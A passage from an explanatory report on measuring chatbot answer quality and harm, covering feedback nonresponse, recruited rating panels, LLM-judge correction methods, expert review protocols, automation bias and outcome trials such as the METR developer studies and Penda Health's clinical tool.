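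In the real survey, people who agreed late were more likely than those who agreed early to live in large cities, work full time, have a degree and have a high income. The early and late responders did not differ significantly in gender, race or marital status. A survey that stopped after the first stage would have under-represented city residents, full-time workers, graduates and people with high incomes.

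A chatbot developer could treat thumbs as the inexpensive first stage. In the worked example, users left 98,700 answers unrated, and about 90.3% of those satisfied them. The developer picks 500 of these answers at random and asks the users whether they were satisfied. If everyone replies, about 451 will say yes, and the developer combines the two stages:

(900 + 98,700 × 451/500) / 100,000 = 90%

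The 1,300 clicks now count for only 1.3% of the total, and the 500 replies count for the rest. The margin of error is about 2.6 points. The developer also learns that satisfied users click on about 1% of answers and dissatisfied users on about 4%. It can use these rates to reweight its thumbs data until people's habits change.

Many users won't reply. If 20% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied ones answer the follow-up, the estimate will be 82%, which is 8 points too low, compared with 21 for the raw score. The follow-up reduces the bias because dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond as satisfied ones, instead of four times as likely, but the data are still missing not at random.

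Repeated follow-up can greatly raise the response rate. Smith cites two surveys in which about 40% of the people in the second stage eventually took part. In test surveys by the US Census Bureau in 2000 and 2001, staff followed up letters with phone calls and then home visits to a random subsample, and reached a weighted response rate of 95.9%. Chatbot companies are unlikely to visit people at home, and even statistics agencies try to limit the cost of follow-up. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey twice restricted its follow-up phone calls to a random subsample.

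A cheaper method is to show randomly chosen users a question such as "Did this answer help you?" as they read the answer. Few users see the question, so it disrupts few conversations. Users may still ignore it, but the developer knows how many people saw it. The developer can also test for bias by making the question more prominent for a random half of these users. If the more prominent version brings more replies and a higher share of positive ones, the people who reply only to that version are probably more satisfied than those who would reply to either.

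If hardly anyone replies, selecting people at random makes little difference. According to *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, when most people decline, those who answer have in effect volunteered. Even if everyone replied, their answers would measure only satisfaction.

### Choosing the people who give feedback

A developer can also recruit people to try its models instead of sampling from its own users, which lets it include groups who rarely use the product or rarely give feedback. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, one of the most detailed studies of this kind, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. All were English speakers who had signed up with Prolific, a company that finds participants for online research.

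Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set up 33 separate national studies, with quotas to keep countries with many Prolific workers from dominating. Participants typically held six conversations on topics they chose, but two had to involve their values and two a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

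The ranking of the 21 models depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. A small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and one from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because even random samples of 100 participants gave noticeably different results.

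Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels from the American sample, took the model that each panel rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated it. Panels of 10 or 20 made worse choices than panels of 100, and all-male panels made worse choices for the population than representative ones. Panels of 100 white participants seemed to do better than representative panels for the overall population, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer that looked only at the average would have missed this. Even the American sample's favourite model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

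The models date from 2023, but newer work with far more people also found differences between groups. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Participants talked to two anonymous models at once and then picked a winner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models after the results were weighted to match the census.

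Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A leaderboard with mostly young voters could therefore give a high rank to a model that older people like much less.

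Participants declared a tie in 10% of cases when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally trustworthy in most conversations, or people may not have been able to tell the difference, as can happen when errors are plausible.

Petrova and colleagues all work for Prolific, which benefits if developers decide they need carefully recruited participants. In both studies, matching the sample to the census didn't make it random, since everyone in it chose to sign up for paid online studies. Participants in both talked to the chatbots because it was their task, and few would have had as much at stake as a landlord with a real tenant.

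### Reaching people who never used the chatbot

Everyone in both studies talked to the models directly, so neither study can show how an answer affects outsiders such as the landlord's tenant. A survey of the general public would include only a few such people. If the 1,000 harms in the worked example each fell on a different person in a region of a million, a random survey of 1,000 residents would reach about one of those people.

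It would be more efficient to start with people who experienced the kind of event that the harm produces. Suppose 4,000 tenants in the region got their deposits back late, and a chatbot's advice contributed to 200 of those delays. A random sample of 400 of these tenants would include about 20 whose delays the advice contributed to. A tenants' association or tribunal might help find tenants whose deposits were late, though its records would mainly cover people who had already complained.

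The interviewer would need to ask the tenant what happened, because she may not know whether a chatbot was responsible. The landlord would know, but he might refuse to take part or blame the chatbot to excuse himself.

When reviewers in the developer's own audit find wrong advice about another person, the developer could also ask the user for permission to contact that person. Many users would refuse, especially those who had treated the other person badly, so the sample would probably miss some of the worst cases. Interviews with tenants avoid this problem because they don't need the landlord's consent.

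### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

Expert reviewers are expensive, but a language model can label all 100,000 answers cheaply. Labelling everything removes the error due to sampling, but not the model's own mistakes. These matter most when harm is rare. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, *r* the share of harmful answers that the model catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

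measured share = *r* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

If θ is 1%, a model that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 1.9% of all answers, almost twice the true share of harmful ones. More than half of the flagged answers will be harmless. Dobi and colleagues use a language model to label their samples, and they concentrate on reducing false alarms for this reason.

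Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human labels to measure the model's average error, and then subtracts it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula. If *Ŷ* is the model's label and *Y* the human's (1 for good, 0 for bad), then

estimated quality = (average of *Ŷ* where only the model judged) − (average of *Ŷ* − *Y* where both judged)

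Suppose the model accepts all 80,000 good answers and 8,000 of the 10,000 plausible errors, and rejects everything else. Its estimate of quality would be 88%. Experts then judge 400 answers picked at random. They should reject about 32 that the model accepted, so the model's estimate is about 8 points too high and the corrected estimate is about 80%.

The margin of error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 for the 400 expert judgements alone. Without the model, the experts would have to read about 865 answers to get the same margin. The model helps because its labels explain most of the difference between good and bad answers, so the experts' sample only has to estimate the remaining 8 points.

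A poor model can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a number, λ:

estimated quality = average of *Y* + λ × (average of *Ŷ* where only the model judged − average of *Ŷ* where both judged)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. The developer chooses the value that makes the margin of error smallest.

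Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They hid 90% of the votes and used an OpenAI model, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, as a judge to predict which answer people preferred. They repeated this 1,000 times, keeping a different random tenth of the votes visible each time. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival model, a 90% interval based only on the judge's predictions never contained the true result. With PPI++, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should.

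However, the intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with about 23 to 26 points by the usual formula for the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The correction removed the judges' bias, but their predictions were too weak to save any human work. Judges might help more with factual errors, where a good judge can check an answer against a source, than with people's tastes.

The method also depends on picking the human labels at random. If the developer used its 1,300 thumbs ratings instead, it would adjust the model's 88% to 89.5%, further from the true 80%, because users liked the plausible errors too. Some sites use earlier votes to choose which pair of models to compare next, which violates the assumptions behind most versions of the method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a version that allows for this.

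### Sampling private conversations

Random audits require somebody to read conversations that users may have thought were private. People discuss illnesses, debts and quarrels with chatbots, and the people they quarrel with haven't agreed to have those conversations read. Developers often have the most reason not to read the conversations that are most likely to involve harm to others.

Automated analysis lets researchers look for patterns in conversations without reading the transcripts. *Who's in Charge?* used Clio, an Anthropic tool, to study a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest, and then models grouped similar cases and wrote summaries without long quotations. The researchers saw the counts and summaries.

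A low risk score at Pinterest makes an item less likely to enter the sample but never excludes it, but in *Who's in Charge?*, the larger model didn't rate any conversations that the small model had discarded in the first step. A check found that the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the published rates probably miss about a tenth of cases at this step. The developer could correct for this by also having the larger model rate a random sample of the discarded conversations.

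The larger model's mistakes are harder to correct. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is good agreement but not enough to establish a very low rate. The study found signs that users had come to believe something false in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for wrong labels. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, false alarms would account for about 40% of the cases. Prediction-powered inference could measure this error, but only if people read a random sample of the conversations.

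Privacy rules also restricted the study to one conversation at a time. If a user followed some advice and described the result in a new chat a week later, the researchers couldn't connect the two chats.

Asking users for permission lets reviewers read whole conversations, but it brings back self-selection. Suppose users agree to share 20% of the high-risk answers in the worked example and 40% of the rest. Reviewers could then read 2,000 high-risk answers with 160 harms and 36,000 others with 80. The harm rate in this sample would be 0.63% instead of 1%. Post-stratification would recover the 1% only if people in each group who share their conversations are as likely to have caused harm as those who don't. A landlord who suspects he has treated his tenant unfairly may well refuse to share the conversation.

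## Designing expert review that does not repeat the model's errors

A random audit removes selection bias, but in the worked example, reviewers who accept half of the plausible errors still report 85% quality when the true figure is 80%. Reviewers who know the subject can catch some of these errors. A housing lawyer, for example, would probably notice that 60 days is the wrong deadline for returning a deposit. But a confident answer can sway a lawyer too, and she can't learn from its text what the landlord did next.

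### What experts notice and users miss

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared expert and lay judgements of the same AI answers. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model wrote three replies to each post, one without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The researchers were particularly interested in endorsement, which mostly means agreeing with the user about what happened or who was to blame.

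Two clinically trained raters judged 60 of the replies. Ninety-four American adults without clinical training judged the same replies and 30 others, with about three people reading each. The experts agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters spotted only 18 of them (60%). Where the experts agreed that there was no endorsement, the lay majority also found none 86% of the time. The lay raters had instructions to look for endorsement, but users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button do not. The lay raters also found the friend's replies about as helpful as the therapist's, although the friend's contained more endorsement.

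With only thirty instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. But *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants rated how confident they would feel following a chatbot's advice and how difficult the advice would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed.

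Experts can also recognise when a small error matters. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts found answers that were broadly accurate but used the wrong mathematical symbols, so anyone who relied on the equations would have been misled.

However, experts share some of users' tastes. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that therapists, like general users, rated models' answers as clearer, more encouraging and more respectful than answers by licensed therapists. The models' answers may have been clearer. But if a developer asks experts only for an overall score, good style can offset bad advice in that score, so it is safer to ask about specific faults.

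### How far experts agree with one another

HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, grades each answer against criteria written by physicians. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to Chinese medical cases. Two groups of physicians separately checked 11 models' answers to 250 cases against 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, making 82,500 decisions per group.

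The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria an answer met and those it missed, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The score averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across models. When agreement was low, the answer was often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Some of the disagreement may reflect experience, since one group was mostly junior doctors and the other mostly more senior ones.

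Experts may agree less when they have to find the faults themselves. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged the same 70 chatbot answers about medicines. The beginner found false information in 46% of them, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, so the two more experienced evaluators reported the lowest and highest error rates. Although the three disagreed about which answers contained mistakes, they each preferred a physician's answer to the chatbot's at least 97% of the time.

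### A protocol for expert review

A developer can design expert review to limit the influence of both the model and any one expert's opinion. In the protocol below, two experts judge each answer separately, and each answers the question herself before seeing the model's answer. Neither knows which model wrote it or how users rated it. The developer includes some answers with known errors and records the experts' disagreements before anyone resolves them. Experiments support some of these steps, while others rest mostly on reasoning.

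#### Answering before seeing the model's answer

The housing lawyer reads the landlord's question and writes down the deadline and the law that sets it before opening the chatbot's answer. This order is meant to guard against confirmation bias. Recording answers first also lets the developer count how often experts change a right answer to a wrong one after reading the model's.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians submitted treatment plans both without AI and with it. Comparing the two sets of plans shows what the AI changed. To find out whether answering before seeing the AI's plan protects experts from repeating the AI's errors, researchers would also need a group that saw the AI's plan first.

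*EduPanel* (2026) offers indirect support. Experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's judgements, some with planted errors, and could revise their ratings. They changed 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. Experts who have committed to a view may therefore be hard to mislead, but they may also ignore good advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who reported that over-reliance on AI can be reduced by "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that make people think before they accept advice, such as answering first.

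Answering before seeing the model's answer gives less protection to an expert who has already read many of its answers, because Glickman and Sharot found that the bias spread to people's first answers too. Mixing in answers from other models might help, but this is a guess.

The developer also shouldn't treat the expert's own answer as the answer key. When physicians wrote answers to 285 of the *ClinConsensus* cases, other physicians judged that the answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. An expert who marked the model down for every point she hadn't thought of herself would reject some good answers.

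#### Using two experts who work separately

Suppose two experts each accept half of the plausible errors in the worked example, and that their mistakes are independent. They then both accept a quarter of these errors. If a third expert correctly judges every answer on which they disagree, the team misses 2,500 plausible errors, compared with 5,000 for one expert, and reports 82.5% quality instead of 85%. If both experts accept the same errors, the second catches nothing the first missed. This is a reason to choose experts with different backgrounds, such as a housing lawyer and an adviser from a tenants' association.

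Physicians' disagreements are the best evidence that one expert is not enough. Agreement was lower still in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), where experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts chose the same report 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, although the comparison covered only ten pairs.

#### Hiding the model's identity and users' ratings

Beliefs about who wrote an answer can affect how people judge it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, online participants rated answers as more empathic when they thought a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. Chatbot answers attributed to a physician received the highest ratings. The participants were lay people judging empathy, and the effect may be smaller when experts check facts. In the study of mental health answers, participants who correctly recognised the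 models' answers still rated them more highly.

Answers sometimes reveal their source. *MedBot vs RealDoc*, which asked experts to rate answers about rare diseases without knowing who wrote them, had to drop four model answers that identified the writer as an AI. Reviewers who read many of one model's answers may also recognise its style.

The case for hiding users' ratings from expert reviewers rests on reasoning. A thumbs-up is another suggestion that the answer is good, so an expert who sees it no longer provides an independent check on users' opinions. The developer should also hide whether a risk classifier flagged the answer, because reviewers who know that an answer comes from the high-risk group may look harder for faults, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

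#### Planting known errors

If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about half of the real errors of that kind. The planted errors have to be as subtle as the real ones, because reviewers who miss subtle errors can still catch obvious ones such as garbled text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method of changing a correct answer as little as possible is a good way to make them. In *EduPanel*, experts could usually tell planted errors from the AI's correct judgements. Their average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct judgements.

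The developer also shouldn't leave it to a model to judge which errors matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two generations of the same model family graded the seriousness of 171 omissions from clinical notes. They agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18). One model rated as critical 37 of 52 omissions that the other had put in a less serious category. In *One note in three* (2026), a physician graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. The models had rated seven of these facts critical, and the physician gave only three of those seven the same rating. This was a single physician, who had also helped write the study and its grading rules.

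Planting errors in the answers that experts review might keep them alert, or might make them so suspicious that they reject good answers. The developer can check whether they reject good answers by also planting some that it knows are correct.

#### Recording disagreements before resolving them

Once two experts have discussed an answer and agreed on a verdict, nobody can tell whether the case was clear or the more senior expert got her way. The rule for settling disagreements also affects the result. Suppose both experts reject 60 of 400 answers and just one rejects another 30. The developer will report that 15% of the answers are bad if both experts must reject an answer, and 22.5% if one rejection is enough.

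A model can't reliably fill in a missing record of where experts disagreed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of scientific papers, and used a model to predict where experts would disagree. The model sometimes confidently predicted agreement when the experts disagreed, and sometimes predicted disagreement when they agreed. A written record also makes it harder to dismiss concerns like those of the testers whom OpenAI overruled in April 2025.

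### Warning reviewers about AI errors

The easiest precaution is to tell reviewers that the model makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this with the task from their earlier work, in which people classified tissue samples and an AI always mislabelled one kind.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warned groups read that AI systems can be biased or make wrong recommendations. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

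| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
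| Third | General warning, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

Warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments, in some cases by about half or more. But in the first experiment, the only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, in the second half of their work with the AI. The differences afterwards could have been due to chance. The general warning had a clearer effect in the second experiment, but made almost no difference in the third while people were using the AI.

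Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still reduced errors afterwards. They conclude this because the warned group then did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Even with a warning, people who had used the AI made more than twice as many errors as those who hadn't.

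Knowing that an AI makes mistakes isn't enough to resist them. The uninformed students in the first experiment guessed afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed the wrong ones most often of any group. Warnings didn't make people reject correct recommendations in that experiment, but in a study by Gaba and colleagues (2024), cited by Vicente and Matute, people warned about bias were less likely to trust a fair model.

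When an audit is meant to measure the error rate, telling reviewers that some answers are wrong is safer than giving them a number. Reviewers who read that 20% of answers are wrong may reject about 20%, whatever the true rate is.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. It also requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and it seems to be the first named in EU law.

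The Act's duty concerning awareness of automation bias applies only to providers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this is the wrong party, or at least too few parties, because automation bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A hospital might buy a diagnostic system that comes with a clear warning, then give its doctors two minutes per case and question them whenever they overrule it. The provider, which controls the design and the warning, cannot change that workload or those incentives. The Act does require deployers to choose people with the necessary skills and competence for oversight.

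The third warning experiment suggests another weakness, since awareness did little to stop people from following the AI while they were using it. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and suggest that its accompanying technical standards should refer to current research. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied on a system too much requires knowing what the right decision was, and that is often unknown.

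Article 14 concerns people who oversee high-risk systems in use, so it would not cover most of the reviewing described here, in which staff grade a general chatbot's answers. The rules on high-risk systems also don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Correcting for the errors that reviewers miss

Even careful experts miss some errors. A developer that knows how many they miss can correct its estimate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It rearranges the earlier formula for a model's labels:

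true share of bad answers = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *m* is the share of all answers that reviewers flag as bad, *r* is the share of bad answers they catch, and *f* is the share of good answers they wrongly flag.

In the worked example, reviewers flag all 10,000 visible errors and 5,000 of the 10,000 plausible ones, so *m* is 15%. They catch 15,000 of the 20,000 bad answers, so *r* is 75%. If they flag no good answers, dividing *m* by *r* gives the true share, 15/0.75 = 20%. If they also wrongly reject one good answer in 16, they flag 20% of all answers, and the formula still gives the true share, (20 − 6.25) / (75 − 6.25) = 20%.

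To estimate *r* and *f*, the developer has reviewers judge a gold set, meaning cases whose correct judgement someone established independently of the model and those reviewers. For the deposit question, a lawyer who hadn't seen any chatbot's answer could look up the deadline in the law.

The gold set has to be reasonably large. If it contains 100 bad answers and reviewers catch 75, the margin of error on *r* is about 8.5 points, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 18% to 23% even if *m* is exact. The correction also magnifies errors in *m*, especially when reviewers are poor at telling good answers from bad. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study caught 60% of endorsements and wrongly flagged 14% of the other cases. With reviewers like these, a one-point error in *m* would become an error of more than two points in the corrected figure.

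The gold set also needs the same mix of errors as the chatbot's real answers. The 75% is an average of 100% for visible errors and 50% for plausible ones. A gold set containing only plausible errors would put *r* at 50% and the estimated share of bad answers at 30%. The mix can change over time. If the developer fixes half of the visible errors, 15% of answers will be bad and reviewers will flag 10%, but the formula would give 13% if *r* were still set at 75%.

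### Gold sets built with the model's help

Experts can label a gold set faster if a model proposes labels for them to confirm. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* used a similar method. For 200 scenarios, physicians saw a model's score for an AI's treatment plan beside a reference answer, and either confirmed or corrected the score. The researchers used the physicians' scores to calibrate the scoring model, and its final scores then matched the physicians' exactly in 89% of cases. The reference answers would have helped the physicians catch mistakes, but some of the agreement may come from physicians accepting the model's initial scores when they would have given different ones themselves.

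Such a gold set can make the correction useless. Suppose the experts who build it read the chatbot's answers first and mistake half of the plausible errors for good answers. The gold set then lists those errors as good, and the developer uses it to test its reviewers:

| How experts built the gold set | *r* | *f* | Corrected share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the model | 75% | 0% | 20% |
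| With the model, missing the same plausible errors as the reviewers | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| With the model, missing a random half of the plausible errors | 83% | 2.9% | 15% |

In the second row, the reviewers seem perfect because the gold set repeats their mistakes. In the third, they sometimes catch a bad answer that the gold set lists as good, and the developer counts this as a false alarm. The result is 15% in both rows because the correction can only recover the share of bad answers that the people who built the gold set would have found if they had reviewed everything themselves.

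Replacing the experts with a second model doesn't guarantee independence either. Chi and colleagues warn that models used as judges may share blind spots with the models they assess. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the model that assessed reviews was too lenient with AI-written reviews and stricter with human-written ones.

### Cost, scarce experts and legitimate disagreement

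If two experts each spent 20 minutes on every answer in a 400-answer audit, they would need a combined 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, not counting time to resolve disagreements. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about that long on each question. Experts are also hard to recruit. Only four of the seven invited for *MedBot vs RealDoc* finished the survey. Those who agree to review AI answers may think better of AI than their colleagues do, which would bring back a form of selection bias.

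A gold set doesn't always save work. If a fifth of answers are bad, experts have to judge about 500 random answers to find 100 bad ones. That is more than the audit contains, so the developer might as well report the experts' result. The correction saves money only if cheaper reviewers carry out many audits and the same gold set works for all of them. The developer would still need to replace some cases whenever the model or the reviewers changed. Planting errors costs less than finding real ones, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot.

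Training a model on experts' judgements is another way to save money. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' decisions, and it agreed with each group of physicians slightly better than the groups agreed with each other (an average macro-F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77). The model imitates physicians well, but it may also have learned any mistakes they share.

Some disagreements don't come from mistakes. Chi and colleagues' two trained raters agreed well about how soothing a reply was (a weighted kappa of 0.80), but much less about how far it endorsed the user's view (0.40). Even a reply that both raters think takes the user's side may be right to do so, for example if somebody has treated the user unfairly. There may be no correct answer to whether a chatbot was too quick to side with a woman against her sister, as there is to when the law requires a deposit to be returned.

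When two experts reasonably disagree about whether some answers are good, the developer can report a range, from the share of answers that both reject to the share that at least one rejects, and publish the experts' reasons for the answers that only one rejects. A third expert shouldn't decide these cases just to produce a single figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't work for them because it assumes that every answer is either good or bad.

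## Checking answers against what happened afterwards

Experts who judged every answer perfectly would find all 10,000 plausible errors in the worked example, but they couldn't tell from the text which 1,000 harmed somebody. An outcome check compares an answer, or its use, with what happened afterwards. It can reveal errors that nobody noticed while reading, such as plausible advice that led to a late deposit. It can also show that a wrong answer did no harm, or that a correct one didn't help.

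In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public considered AI-generated answers to medical questions as valid as doctors' answers, despite the AI's low accuracy. Checking outcomes would instead mean following people who acted on the answers and recording whether they recovered.

### Follow-up, records and random assignment

The simplest outcome check is to ask users later. A developer could write to the landlord two months after the conversation and ask when he returned the deposit. He knows more by then than he did when he clicked thumbs-up. But he may not reply, he may misremember, and he may still not know that he broke the law.

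Linking conversations to records is stronger than asking users later what happened, because it doesn't depend on their memory or willingness to reply. A clinic can check its files to see which patients came back. With users' permission, a developer might match conversations to tribunal decisions, but these would leave out tenants who never brought a case.

Neither method shows what would have happened without the answer. If 11% of landlords who asked the chatbot returned the deposit late, the chatbot may have caused all of those delays or none. A randomised comparison gives stronger evidence because it estimates the AI's effect. Researchers randomly choose who gets the AI, so the two groups are alike on average in every other way, and then compare their outcomes. They still need follow-up or records to learn those outcomes, so gaps in either can affect the comparison.

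### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared what programmers believed about AI with how long their work took. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

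The researchers measured the effect as

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The developers expected a saving of 24% beforehand and thought afterwards that they had saved 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80.

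A survey of satisfied users would therefore have got even the direction of the effect wrong. Outside experts made the same mistake, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the difference AI made. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel quicker. Screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it.

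The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers reported their own working times, though the researchers could check many of them against the recordings. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. They used tools from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

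### Tasks that developers kept out of the trial

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks done with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). A small slowdown is therefore still possible for both groups.

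METR considers these estimates unreliable because of selection before the coin flip. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

The first trial also had some of this selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

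Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 75% on the other 30, or by 26% overall. If he keeps those 30 out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%. A fair coin flip doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the tasks he submits.

Developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest of these, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR also had trouble measuring time for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

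METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data is only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. One option it is considering is to give developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit but would be less like their own work.

### Clinicians and patients in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern, which the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

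*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Before these visits, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it.

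The officers rated 12.5% of the tool's responses, an unusually high share, and gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of those. All of the officers with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, though only 63% answered. Both the ratings and the experts' scores suggested that the tool was a success.

OpenAI funded that study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded a later trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In that trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts who reviewed what had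 happened to each patient.

| Outcome | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues: not feeling better at the eight-day call | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Korom and colleagues: unplanned return to Penda | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Agweyu and colleagues: treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Agweyu and colleagues: hospitalised or died | 0.3% | 0.4% |

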